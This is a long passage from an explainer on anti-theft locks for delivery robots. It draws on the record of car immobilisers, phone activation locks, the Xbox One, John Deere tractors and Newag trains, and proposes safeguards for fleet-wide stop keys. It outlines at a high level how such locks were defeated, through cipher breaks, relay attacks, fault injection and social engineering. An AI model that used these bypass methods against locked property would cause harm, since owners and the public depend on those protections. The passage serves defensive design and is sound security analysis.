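Someone must be able to pair new parts after a repair, and that person can also defeat the lock. If every service centre has a tool that pairs any timer with any drives, a thief needs only one stolen tool or one dishonest technician. A server should approve each pairing, and the approval should apply to one robot and expire within a day or so. Even Caliptra had a flaw of this type. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), its permission to unlock a chip for debugging was not tied to a single chip among those under the same unlocking authority.

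### A lock for the delivery robots

The operator should put the lock in the 12 motor drives and have the lease timer control it. The timer checks stop commands and releases as well as leases. While the robot is allowed to run, the timer sends each drive a fresh permission every second. If the permissions stop arriving, each drive stays on for ten seconds so the robot can sit down, then switches itself off.

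Several things would still defeat this design:

- **Replacing the electronics.** Suppose 12 new drives cost $1,800, a new computer $700 and the labour $500. The thief gains $4,500 by unlocking the robot and keeps $1,500 of it. Someone must first get the new parts to walk, and if that costs $200,000, a criminal group profits only from the 134th robot onwards, compared with the 45th for a software method that cost as much to develop.
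- **Extracting the key from a drive.** Motor drives use cheaper chips than the timer and are probably the weakest part of the pairing. The key works on only one robot. At $6,000 of laboratory work for each, the thief would lose money.
- **A flaw in the timer's code.** This is the worst case, because one discovery would unlock every robot that a thief can get hold of. Keeping the code to a few thousand lines helps, and so does outside testing.
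- **Genuine approval.** A stolen release key or a bribed employee opens the lock without any work on the hardware.
- **Selling the parts.** The motors, frame and sensors still fetch $500.

The operator needs a way to update the timer, because people and AI models are finding flaws faster than developers fix them. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. But an attacker who can forge an update can replace the lock. Updates to the timer should therefore require two signatures, as releases do, and the timer should refuse older versions. The code that checks those updates may have to be permanent, so it should be the smallest and best-tested part.

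### The case for letting owners in

Every protection described so far also works against an honest owner who wants to repair a robot or find out what it is doing. The Unitree case is a good argument for giving owners access to the software. Makris and Finisterre told the company about UniPwn in May 2025, and it stopped answering them in July. Mayoral-Vilches, who was not involved, told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real". An owner locked out of the software could have isolated the robot's Wi-Fi and tried to turn off its Bluetooth, but could not have fixed the flaw. Unitree has since set up a security response centre, and Laflamme found its staff prompt and professional.

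Pairing can also be expensive. Suppose an operator has 1,000 delivery robots, each needs one new motor drive a year, and only the manufacturer can pair it. If the manufacturer charges $100 each time, the operator pays $100,000 a year for a step that takes a few minutes. If the manufacturer goes out of business, a robot with one failed drive becomes scrap. Tyson presents the laptop owner's success as a way to keep locked machines from being thrown away. A 2024 Oregon law restricts the use of pairing to block independent repair of many consumer electronics.

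Giving the owner a release key would answer these complaints better than removing the lock, which would also help thieves. The robot stores the buyer's public key at the time of sale, and the buyer's signature can then release the robot or approve new parts. To sell the robot, the owner signs a message naming the next owner's key. A thief has no such signature and so cannot release the robot. On a leased robot, the operator's key stays in place until the customer has paid, so a customer disputing a bill cannot release the robot.

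If an owner loses their key, the manufacturer could replace it after seeing proof of purchase, but should first notify the registered owner and wait perhaps two weeks. This gives the real owner time to object if a thief has forged the receipt. In case it goes bankrupt, the manufacturer could leave a separate recovery code for each robot with an independent custodian. A single code for all robots would be simpler to store, but anyone who stole it could unlock every robot.

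Independent repairers can also have access. A server could approve pairing for anyone who asks, unless the robot or the replacement part is on a list of stolen goods. The operator would still want a record of who paired what.

Putting the lock in the drives also lets the maker leave the main computer open. Owners could inspect and replace the software there, because the lock doesn't depend on it. This would suit robots for universities and developers. Laflamme reports that one of the Go2 flaws will probably remain in the EDU version because of what that version is for. With the lock in the drives, an intruder who took over such a robot's computer still could not keep it running after its lease expired.

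Owner-held keys work less well in a safety recall. If engineers find that a 40-kilogram robot may lunge at pedestrians, its owner should not be able to unlock it just because deliveries are late. The timer could keep one flag for theft and another for safety. The owner's key would clear the theft flag, but the safety flag would clear only after the owner installs corrected software or an independent inspector approves the repair. The manufacturer would then have some power over a machine it no longer owns, and might be tempted to call a commercial dispute a safety problem. Requiring an outside body to countersign every safety stop longer than a few days would limit that temptation.

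## How long locks have held on cars, phones, consoles, tractors and trains

Cars and phones offer better evidence of how long a lock lasts than robots do, because robots have not been on sale long enough or in large enough numbers. Every new car in the European Union has had an immobiliser since 1998, and Apple has locked stolen iPhones since 2013.

A lock can fail first when someone publicly shows how to defeat it, and again later when thieves get a method practical enough to use every day. Years may pass between the two, and sometimes thieves never use the published method because they have found an easier one.

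### Engine immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser must recognise the key before the engine can start. This defeats hot-wiring, in which a thief starts the car by joining wires behind the ignition lock.

In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) measured how the device affected car theft in the Netherlands. Cars with immobilizers are newer, and a car's age affects its chance of being stolen, so simply comparing cars with and without the device would be misleading. They instead used the EU rule as a natural experiment, because it led carmakers to make the device standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, regardless of each model's risk of theft. They studied 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the Mercedes E-class, using national theft records from 1995 to 2008, and adjusted for the model, the car's age, the year it was made and the year of the theft.

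The immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%. Some thefts moved to cars without the device, which became about 26% more likely to be stolen once protected versions were on sale, though this estimate is imprecise. Thieves could guess which cars lacked the device because Dutch number plates reveal a car's age. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a net reduction of 46%. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40% and the cost of preventing one theft at €1,700, based on fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each.

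The subtraction is only a rough guide to total thefts, which depend on how many cars have the device. If all cars started with the same risk of theft, the two percentages would mean 23% fewer thefts if half the cars had the device and 62% fewer if nine in ten did.

In the first years after engine immobilisers were introduced, thieves had to steal the key or carry the car away on a truck. According to van Ours and Vollaard, thieves took about ten years to find an electronic way round the immobiliser, by reprogramming the car's engine controls. This took preparation and technical knowledge that a joyrider was unlikely to have.

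American data show a similar pattern. Farrell's *The Great American Car Crime Decline* found that theft of vehicles with electronic immobilisers fell 80% relative to a matched comparison group.

### Cars sold without the lock

The United States did not require immobilisers, and Hyundai and Kia were slow to adopt them. In 2015, immobilisers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia model series, compared with 96% for all other makers, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2025), a study of US insurance claims.

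Before 2020, owners of these cars made theft claims at close to the national average rate. Then people began posting videos on social media that showed how to steal the cars. Automotive Dive reported that theft claims were 11 times as high in the second half of 2023 as in the first half of 2020. A low theft rate is therefore weak evidence that a product is hard to steal, because thieves may not have learned how yet.

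In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a software update that lets the car start only with a key in the ignition. Drivers activate it by locking the doors with the key fob. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the update, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole car. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* had earlier reported larger reductions of 53% and 64%. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that the gap narrowed because thieves were losing interest in both updated and non-updated cars.

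The update's effect may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Owners chose whether to install it, and those who visited a dealer to get it may also park more carefully. The analysis adjusted for factors including the driver's age, the state and the local density of vehicles, but it could not adjust for how careful owners were.

However, vandalism claims were 50% higher on updated cars, possibly because thieves broke in and damaged the car before finding that it would not start. Updated cars carried a window sticker meant to deter thieves, but some evidently did not read it or believe it.

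By December 2024, only 41% of the eligible Hyundais in the insurers' database had the update. Theft claims for the eligible cars had fallen about 70% from their mid-2023 peak, but at 10 to 11 per 1,000 insured cars a year they were still more than three times the national average. In 2025 Hyundai and Kia settled with 35 states, agreeing to give owners of more than 4 million cars a free metal protector for the ignition lock and to put immobilisers in all future US models (Shepardson, 2025, *Hyundai, Kia Agree to Retrofit 4M US Vehicles to Address Theft Concerns*).

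### Breaking the immobiliser's ciphers

When a driver tries to start the car, the immobiliser sends a random number to a chip in the key. The chip scrambles it using a secret number that is also stored in the car, and returns the result. The method of scrambling is called a cipher. Anyone who learns the secret number can make a working copy of the key.

Researchers have publicly broken four of the most widely used systems:

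| System | Year published | Length of the secret | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DST40 | 2005 | 40 bits | The secret was short enough to find by trying every possibility |
| Hitag2 | 2012 | 48 bits | The cipher leaked enough information to recover the secret in about six minutes |
| Megamos Crypto | 2015 | 96 bits | The cipher was weak, and some carmakers chose predictable secrets |
| DST80 | 2020 | 80 bits | Some carmakers generated the secret from too little random data |

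The DST40 team, from Johns Hopkins University and RSA Laboratories, worked out the unpublished cipher and built a machine for under $3,500 that could find a key's secret in less than an hour. They then started their own Ford with a device that imitated its key. This was about seven years after the EU rule took effect, and electronic methods still seem to have been uncommon among thieves.

Longer secrets helped less than they should have because some carmakers generated them in predictable ways. An 80-bit secret has about a trillion times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, but Toyota derived its DST80 secrets from a serial number that anyone near the key could read, and Hyundai and Kia used only 24 random bits, which allow about 17 million values. A robot maker could make the same mistake when giving each robot its own key, and a buyer could not tell from the specification.

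Volkswagen obtained a court order in 2013 that delayed the Megamos paper by two years, but the cars already on the road still had the same flawed chips when the paper came out.

### Relay and wiring attacks

Most modern cars unlock and start when the key is nearby. In a relay attack, thieves use radio equipment to extend the signal between a car and a key inside the owner's house. They don't need to break the cipher, because the real key is responding and the car doesn't check how far away it is. Researchers at ETH Zurich tested the attack in 2011 on ten models from eight manufacturers, and it worked on all ten.

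In 2023 the engineer Ken Tindell described how thieves had stolen a colleague's Toyota by connecting a device to internal wiring they could reach from outside. The device sent a forged message that the key was valid, and other parts of the car accepted it because they did not check where it came from. A robot has the same weakness if its motor drives act on any message that arrives on the right wire. Pairing the drives with the lease timer is meant to prevent this.

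Neither method requires breaking a cipher, so thieves can buy equipment without understanding how it works. Thieves stole an estimated 106,000 vehicles in the UK in the year to September 2023, up from 72,000 the year before, according to Aviva's *Can installing a car immobiliser affect my car insurance?*. The figures do not separate electronic thefts from others, such as those using a stolen key.

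Theft has since fallen in some places. The National Insurance Crime Bureau counted about 850,000 vehicle thefts in the United States in 2024, 17% fewer than in 2023. In London, vehicle crime fell by 13.9% in the year to March 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. However, that category normally includes thefts from cars as well as thefts of cars.

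### What phone locks did to theft

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. It ties an iPhone to its owner's Apple account, and nobody can set the phone up again without that account's password. Erasing the phone does not remove the lock, because Apple's servers keep the record and the phone must contact them during set-up.

Over the next 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and smartphone thefts in London fell by half, according to Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015). These are year-on-year comparisons without a control group, so some of the fall may have come from policing or a general decline in street crime.

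Comparing brands gives a better test. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) reported in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple* that San Francisco police data showed a 38% fall for Apple and a 12% rise for Samsung, which did not yet have an equivalent lock as standard. Some thieves may have switched brands, as car thieves did, but Apple remained by far the most popular target. Claims Journal (2014) reported that robberies of Apple products in New York fell 19% in the first five months of 2014, and that New York's attorney general said crimes against people with unprotected phones had surged.

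The iPhone's activation lock held for about eight months before the first public bypass, a service called doulCi that two hackers offered in May 2014. It posed as Apple's activation server. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the permanent startup code of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Tools based on the flaw could get past the lock screen, but the phone usually could not make calls afterwards. Apple could not correct the code in phones it had already sold, though later models do not have the flaw.

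### Why phone theft continued

London had 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). Yet Apple told British MPs in June 2025 that 91% of its UK users had Activation Lock on. The transcript of that hearing, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), also records a police estimate that 80% of the phones reported stolen in London were iPhones.

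Thieves kept stealing locked phones because people kept buying them. A thief doesn't need to know whether a phone can be unlocked if the buyer pays either way. A stolen phone sold on the street for £300 to £400, compared with £1,000 to £1,300 new. The Metropolitan Police's *Met dismantles suspected smuggling gang in UK's largest phone theft crackdown* reported that some phones sold for up to $5,000 in China.

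It is less clear what the buyers did with the phones. Apple (2025) says thieves will most likely strip a phone for parts if they cannot reactivate it. According to The Independent, MPs doubted that this explained most of the trade, because police figures showed 78% of stolen phones later connected to networks overseas.

The 78% reconnection rate is hard to explain if the lock worked. If 80% of stolen phones were iPhones and 91% of those had Activation Lock, then about 73% of all stolen phones were locked iPhones. Even if the 22% of stolen phones that failed to reconnect were all locked iPhones, at least 51% of stolen phones were locked iPhones that did reconnect.

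Criminals may have unlocked the phones, or the figure may include phones that were still locked, because an iPhone contacts Apple's servers before it shows the lock screen. The public figures do not separate the two cases, so they do not show how often the lock was defeated. A robot operator should record whether a stolen robot has resumed work, as well as whether it has contacted its servers.

Some criminals get the password from the owner. The Metropolitan Police say that as phone security has improved, criminals have increasingly posed as trusted organisations to get passwords, and have sometimes threatened victims. Others watch someone enter a PIN in a bar, then steal the phone. The owner's data can be worth more than the hardware. In November 2024 a court convicted four members of a smuggling group, who had probably also stolen about £5.1 million using victims' bank and cryptocurrency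 details.

Another way around the lock is to sell the phone's parts. Since 2024 Apple has tied some components to the original owner's account, but they are still worth selling. An expert witness told the MPs that, as she understood it, these components still work in another phone with some loss of function.

A lock that applies in only one country stops working when the device is exported. Mobile networks share a list of stolen phones' identity numbers and refuse to connect those phones, which works fairly well in Britain. But the police say the organisation behind the list covers only about 10% of network operators worldwide. Of the stolen phones they traced, about 28% went to Algeria and another 28% to China or Hong Kong. Thieves often wrapped the phones in foil on the way to prevent anyone from tracking or locking them. Google has added a feature that locks a phone if it goes offline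 in suspicious circumstances, which gives it some of the protection that a lease gives a robot.

### The dispute over a global block

From October 2023, London's police asked Apple and Google to refuse their online services to any phone reported stolen, anywhere in the world. Apple worried that criminals would pretend to own other people's phones and have them blocked, perhaps to blackmail the owners. It said more than 1,000 people a month already tried to impersonate users to get their data or delete their accounts. The police replied that Vodafone saw no significant abuse of the British blocking list, and that anyone who blocked a phone by mistake could unblock it.

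Both had a point. A false block on a phone is usually a short-lived nuisance, which is acceptable if the system makes thousands of stolen phones useless. A false block is harder to justify on a robot that somebody has to collect from the street, and harder still on one that is lifting a patient.

In March 2026, the Metropolitan Police commissioner threatened to ask for legislation unless the industry made stolen phones unusable by June (*Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*). That June, the police announced that Apple had changed its security worldwide and would share information about stolen phones. The police said a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been successfully reactivated, but gave no percentage.

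Phone thefts in London fell to 71,867 in 2025. From January to August 2026 there were 39,793, 19% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The timing of this fall does not fit Apple's change very well as an explanation. The police figures imply that thefts were down about 21% year on year from January to May and about 16% from June to August, so they did not fall faster after the announcement. The police had also made hundreds of arrests and concentrated on Westminster, where thefts almost halved. Apple's change may take longer to show an effect, since buyers abroad first have to discover that the phones no longer work.

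### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013 and designed it to run only software the company had signed, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*. The likely attacker is the console's owner, who can work on it at home for as long as they like. Nobody publicly broke its hardware protection for just over 12 years, until the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss in March 2026. In mid-2024, a public exploit called Collateral Damage had already used a flaw in the operating system to let owners run unsigned software on ordinary consoles, but it left the hardware protection intact.

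Bliss is a fault attack on the Xbox One's permanent startup code. Brief disturbances to the chip's power supply made the chip skip setting up its memory protection and then run Gaasedelen's own code, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). Gaasedelen also had to build tools to observe the chip, because Microsoft had disabled the usual ways of looking inside.

Microsoft also made the chip pause for random periods during startup, so that attackers could not easily tell when to interfere. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* estimates that finding the right timing took between 100,000 and several million restarts. At one second per restart, 100,000 would take about 28 hours and a million about 12 days. A patient researcher can automate the restarts, but finding out where to look took skill and probably much more effort.

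TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that Microsoft cannot patch the flaw, but that the attack works only on the original version of the console and is impractical for widespread use. So the attack has not yet led to a cheap tool, and few people now have much to gain from one.

Other consoles' locks failed much sooner. Researchers published a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's permanent startup code 13 months after the console's launch in March 2017. The code did not check the length of a request sent over USB, so an attacker could make it run unsigned software. The PlayStation 3's lock lasted about four years. Sony had reused a number that should have been different in every signature, which let hackers calculate the company's secret signing key and sign software for any PlayStation 3. The Xbox One is therefore closer to a best case for robot makers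 than to a likely outcome.

Besides good engineering, a developer mode may help explain why the Xbox One's lock held for so long. Since 2016, owners have been able to pay a small fee to switch the console into this mode and run their own programs, so hobbyists who only wanted to experiment had less reason to attack the lock. Sony had done the opposite in April 2010, when it removed the PlayStation 3's option to run Linux, and hackers defeated that console's security within a year. Two consoles can't prove that openness protects a lock, but they support leaving a robot's main computer open and putting the lock elsewhere.

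### Stolen tractors in Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian soldiers occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer, according to a local businessman who spoke to CNN. Some travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not use them because somebody had locked them remotely.

This is probably the closest precedent for remotely disabling a stolen robot, but the evidence is limited. The businessman said the thieves had found advisers who were trying to bypass the lock. No public account shows whether they succeeded or exactly how the lock worked. He also expected the thieves to make some money from spare parts, even if they never got a machine started.

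In 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that American farmers were repairing their own tractors with cracked John Deere software, some of it from Ukraine. In August 2022 a researcher known as Sick Codes showed that he could take full control of the touchscreen computer in a Deere tractor after working directly on its circuit board. That kind of access would defeat any lock enforced by that computer, but it does not prove that he could have restarted a tractor that a dealer had locked.

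### Locked trains in Poland

In 2022 several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired three members of a hacking group called Dragon Sector to find out why. They reported that one version of the trains' software locked a train after it had stood for days at a competitor's workshop, and another locked it after someone replaced a particular component. The hackers found such code in most of the roughly 30 trains they examined.

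The hackers got the first trains running within months and published their findings in December 2023. Newag denied installing the locks and sued them and the workshop.

Whoever wrote the code, it failed against a lawful operator with a contract to fulfil and enough money to hire specialists, a kind of attacker that a robot maker is likely to underestimate. Some of the trains also had an undocumented way to clear the lock using buttons in the driver's cab. Once one person reveals such a method, the lock no longer protects any of those trains, whereas a signed release for a single machine would unlock only that machine.

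### The record compared

| Sector | Time to first public break | Cost of a bypass | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | About 7 years from the EU rule; thieves took about 10 | Under $3,500 of equipment for DST40 in 2005 | 72% less theft of protected cars, and 40 to 46% less after allowing for displacement |
| Phones | 8 months | Sometimes only a convincing message to the owner | 25 to 50% fewer thefts in the first year in three cities, but 81,439 in London in 2024 |
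| Consoles (Xbox One) | Just over 12 years for the hardware protection; a software exploit was public by mid-2024 | Expert work and at least 100,000 restarts to break the hardware protection | No public figure |
| Tractors (John Deere) | Unclear; cracked repair software was in use by 2017 | No public figure | One reported theft in which the machines would not work on arrival |
| Trains (Newag) | Months, once the workshop hired specialists | Months of work by three people | No known thefts prevented; it stopped lawful operators |

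The times in the table are counted from different events: a legal requirement for cars, a product launch for phones and consoles, and the first serious attempt to break the lock for trains. When the count starts at a requirement or a launch, a lock that nobody has tried to break can look as durable as one that has resisted experts for a decade.

### Applying the record to robots

The clearest lesson for robots is to put the lock in every unit at the factory and leave it on. The EU's immobilisers went into every new car, whereas nearly two years of free updates reached 41% of eligible Hyundais. Trustonic, which locks phones for lenders and mobile networks in 35 countries, enrols each phone by serial number before it reaches the shop. If the delivery operator enrolled its robots the same way, one stolen from a truck on the way to the depot would need a lease before it could move.

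Robot thieves are also likely to copy car and phone thieves by targeting the people who can open the lock. A thief may phone the operator's help desk, pretend to be a technician and ask for a release. Staff who can read out an unlocking code will eventually read one to a criminal. Requiring signatures from two officers' hardware keys prevents this, though someone might still trick both officers into approving the wrong robot. The approval screen should show whether anyone has reported the robot stolen.

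The comparison with cars is less reliable for stop commands. An immobiliser protects a car whenever the key is absent, but a stop command protects a robot only after someone notices the theft and the message gets through. The Dutch results are a better guide to a lease, which, like an immobiliser, needs no decision at the time of the theft. A thief could still use the robot until the lease ran out.

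Estimates based on phones may also overstate how much a lock reduces a stolen robot's value, because a phone without its software is worth little except as parts. A robot has motors, batteries and sensors that other machines can use, and a university laboratory might fit its own computer to the frame. The earlier calculations assumed that a stolen delivery robot would fetch $5,000 unlocked and $500 as parts, so the lock removed 90% of its value to a thief. If the parts fetched $2,000, the lock would remove only 60%. Pairing the drives would make them less useful to a thief, but the motors would still work with other suitable drives.

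On the other hand, a robot thief has few possible customers compared with the millions available to a phone thief. Police believed that one gang might have exported up to 40% of phones stolen in London, and the market for stolen robots would be smaller and perhaps even more concentrated. That would make a shared list of stolen serial numbers more useful, though this advantage will shrink as robots become common.

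A console owner who defeats the lock saves the price of some games, while a thief who unlocks a delivery robot gains $4,500. Robot locks will therefore attract better-funded attacks, and AI models now help people find the flaws. A robot lock that copies the Xbox One's design may not hold for 12 years, as the Xbox One's did.

For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that a lock in well-designed hardware will hold for five to seven years after the robot goes on sale. That estimate is a judgement from a handful of cases, and a single bad mistake could cut it to months, as Nintendo found. For a lock in ordinary software, the operator should assume that someone will publish a bypass within a year. Even with a hardware lock, a robot sold in 2027 and retired in 2042 would need a new lease timer at least once, and probably twice, so the timer should be a separate module that the operator can replace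 without rebuilding the robot.

Whether the lock is worth its price depends on how often thieves steal robots. Suppose it adds $100 to each of the 1,000 delivery robots and halves theft for five years. If thieves would otherwise take 2% of the fleet each year, the lock prevents 50 thefts at $2,000 each. At 0.5% a year, the Dutch car-theft rate in 1995, it prevents only 12 or 13, at about $8,000 each. At that lower rate, an operator whose robots cost less than $8,000 to replace could not justify the lock by theft prevention alone and would also have to count its value in a safety recall.

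The theft figures can't measure that value. A recall that left 28% of dangerous robots operating would be a disaster, even though a lock that defeats 72% of car thieves is a great success. Fortunately, most people who have a recalled robot don't want to defeat the lock.

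## Guarding the power to disable a fleet

A lock that can resist thieves for five years can also resist the robots' owners if an attacker uses it against them. Some Porsche owners in Russia got their cars moving again by disconnecting a battery, but the delivery robots' lock would be harder to bypass. An attacker who gained control of the disabling mechanism could stop all 1,000 robots and keep them stopped.

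### Cars and vacuums under someone else's control

Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, fitted its cars with a device that could keep them from starting if the buyer fell behind on payments. In *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, Carlton (2010) reported that police had arrested a 20-year-old former employee and accused him of using a colleague's password to disable the ignitions and set off the horns of more than 100 cars. Some drivers had to call tow trucks, and some lost pay. The dealership at first blamed mechanical faults.

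Schneier (2010), in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, quotes a Wired report that the dealership had already closed the intruder's own account. He first looked up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 whose cars had the device and started working through it alphabetically. Apparently nothing in the system limited how many cars one account could disable.

Criminals in Russia have since made a business of this. *Li Auto owners in Russia lose cars to account hijacks* (2026) reports that by 3 November they had taken over the accounts of at least 20 owners of cars made by the Chinese company Li Auto. The screens go dark, the Bluetooth key stops working and some cars won't start. The hijackers demand 35,000 to 45,000 rubles to return an account, about a fifth of what they asked in the summer of 2025. A founder of the owners' club calls the new campaign a "conveyor" built for volume.

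Li Auto's distributor has confirmed the thefts, but nobody has established how the hijackers get into the accounts. They may guess passwords, buy data stolen in China, or get login details that owners gave to unofficial workshops. They can then use the same functions as the owner. Some victims have sent documents to Li Auto in China, but none had recovered an account when the article appeared.

A flaw in Shark's robot vacuums let someone use one vacuum's certificate to command others. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a researcher watched one cloud region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of which gave a reply linked to the command feature. Anyone who had extracted the certificate from one vacuum might therefore have been able to command hundreds of thousands. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw before Shark fixed it in July 2026.

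Checking signatures would not have prevented any of this, because each system treated the intruder as authorized to give commands. The operator has to limit what each authorized person or machine can do. A robot's own credentials should allow it only to report its state and renew its own lease.

### Keeping the keys in dedicated hardware

If the operator keeps its stop keys in a file on a server, an intruder can copy the file and use the keys months later. A hardware security module, the server's counterpart to the robot's secure chip, prevents this because the keys never leave it. An intruder who takes over the server can still request signatures, but only until staff cut the connection.

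The module gives little protection if it signs everything the server sends. An intruder could request stops for all 20 groups in the first second and disable the whole fleet. The module should therefore check for itself that an authorised officer approved the order, which the officer would do by plugging in a small device and touching it. Someone who knew a colleague's password would then also need the colleague's device to approve an order.

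Dividing the fleet into 20 groups, each with its own stop key, achieves little if all 20 keys are in one module, because one flaw or one dishonest administrator could expose them all. An operator with 20 depots of 50 robots each could instead put a module in each depot, holding only the key for that depot's robots. If a fire destroyed one module, the operator could not send stop commands to those 50 robots until it installed a new key, but it could still let their leases run out.

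### Separate keys for stopping and releasing

A criminal can charge a ransom only if the victim can't undo the damage. The Li Auto owners couldn't undo it because the stolen account controlled both the car and the means of regaining access to it. The delivery operator already requires two officers to sign each release. If the officers keep their release keys on their own devices, away from the depot modules, somebody who steals every stop key still can't prevent the operator from restarting the robots.

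But the attacker could stop the robots again a minute later, so a release message should be able to carry a new public key for stop commands. The robot then deletes the old key and starts a new counter, in case the attacker has already used the highest possible number on the old one.

### Caps on the number of robots

If thieves take 2% of the fleet each year, the operator loses 20 robots, or about one per depot. Each depot's module can therefore limit head office to two signed stops a day and rarely delay a genuine one. Someone at the depot must approve any further stops that day with a separate device. An intruder at head office could disable at most 40 robots a day across all depots, which is within the operator's ceiling of 50 for any one fault or stolen key.

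The cap has to cover a period of time, because an intruder can get around a limit on each order by sending more orders. It also needs an alarm, because an intruder who stays under the cap can keep disabling machines until someone notices. In Austin, staff noticed strange changes to their records in mid-February, and police made the arrest on 17 March. An intruder limited to two cars a day could have disabled about 60 in that time.

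None of this protects the renewal servers. Anyone who controls them can disable all 1,000 robots by refusing to renew their leases, without signing a stop command. The robots lock only after 24 hours, which gives the operator time to issue emergency extensions with a key that is kept offline.

### Delays for mass orders

When engineers find a dangerous fault in every robot, the operator needs to stop the whole fleet quickly. An order to do that looks exactly like an attack. The operator can get both speed and review by using a short pause, which one officer can order, followed by a lasting stop, which needs several people and takes effect later:

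1. At 14:00 an officer signs a pause. Connected robots sit down within 5 seconds, and will resume at 14:30 unless they receive another order.
2. By 14:15 three of the operator's five key-holders have signed a fleet-wide stop, and the server sends it to every robot.
3. At 14:30 the stop takes effect, unless two holders have signed a cancellation.

If the signatures take longer to collect, two key holders can extend the pause. Cancelling also needs two holders, because otherwise a thief with one key could block every genuine recall.

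A criminal who steals one officer's key can pause the fleet for half an hour. At $200 a day per robot, that costs the operator about $4,200, compared with $200,000 for each day of a lasting stop. To keep the criminal from repeating the pause, each robot should accept only one pause a day with a single signature and require two signatures for any others. Even one pause could leave robots on pedestrian crossings for 30 minutes, so the operator should still guard these keys carefully.

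### Public logs

A log of every order helps the operator notice misuse if an intruder can't edit the log. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers them all. Outsiders keep copies of that final hash, so if anybody changes an old entry, the log's new final hash won't match their copies. Proving that one order is among a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Browsers such as Chrome already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

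The robots can refuse any fleet-wide stop or release order that arrives without proof that it was logged. An attacker with stolen keys would then have to publish the order in the log before using it. Stops for single robots should not need this proof, because a fault in the log would block them. The server can log these stops a minute later.

For each order, the operator can publish the time, the type of order, the number of robots, and a hash of the full order combined with a random number. Publishing the full order would let thieves look up whether a robot had been reported stolen. An auditor or a court can later demand the full order and the random number, and check them against the published hash.

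Somebody also has to read the log, so each depot manager could receive a message whenever head office stops one of their robots. The manager would know within minutes whether there was a reason. If a second employee at the Texas dealership had received similar messages, they would have realized that mechanical faults were an unlikely explanation long before the hundredth car was disabled.

### Three signatures out of five

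Threshold signing is a scheme in which a set number of key-holders must cooperate to produce one valid signature. It starts by dividing the secret key into shares. For a scheme that needs three holders out of five, the operator treats the secret *s* as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

The numbers *a* and *b* are random, and the holders receive f(1) through f(5). If *s* is 7, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, the first three shares are 10, 15 and 22. Any three points determine the curve, and for these three the secret is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two points fit infinitely many such curves. Real systems use remainders after division by a very large prime number, so two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

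In threshold signing, each holder's device uses its own share of the key to compute part of the signature on an order, and a server combines the parts. Combining the shares themselves would briefly put the whole key on one computer, where malicious software could copy it.

These methods are more mature for elliptic curves than for the quantum-resistant signatures that a long-lived robot needs. A simpler alternative is to store five public keys in every robot and require valid signatures from any three. Three ML-DSA-87 signatures total about 14 kilobytes, which takes 0.11 seconds to send at one megabit per second. Separate signatures also let the log record who signed. However, replacing a key holder means updating 1,000 robots, whereas a threshold scheme can issue new shares without changing the public key.

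Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of losing control of their key to an attacker, and is unreachable 10% of the time. If all these events are independent, the chance that an attacker captures at least three of the five keys in a year is:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008, or 0.008%

The operator can't order a stop when at least three holders are unreachable. The same formula, with 0.1 in place of 0.02 and 0.9 in place of 0.98, gives about 0.9%. Other arrangements compare as follows:

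| Signatures required | Chance per year that an attacker can forge an order | Share of the time that nobody can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost zero | 41% |

Requiring three of five officers makes forgery about 250 times rarer than relying on a single officer, and it also makes stops more available because two officers can be missing. Requiring both of two officers, as in the earlier example, made forgery rarer but stops less available, because neither officer could be missing.

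The 0.008% assumes that the operator replaces the keys every year. If it never replaced them and nobody noticed the thefts, an attacker could collect keys slowly. Over a robot's 15-year life, each key would have a 26% chance of being stolen, and the chance that an attacker held at least three would reach about 12%. With yearly replacement, that chance would be about 0.1% over the same period.

### Five holders who fail together

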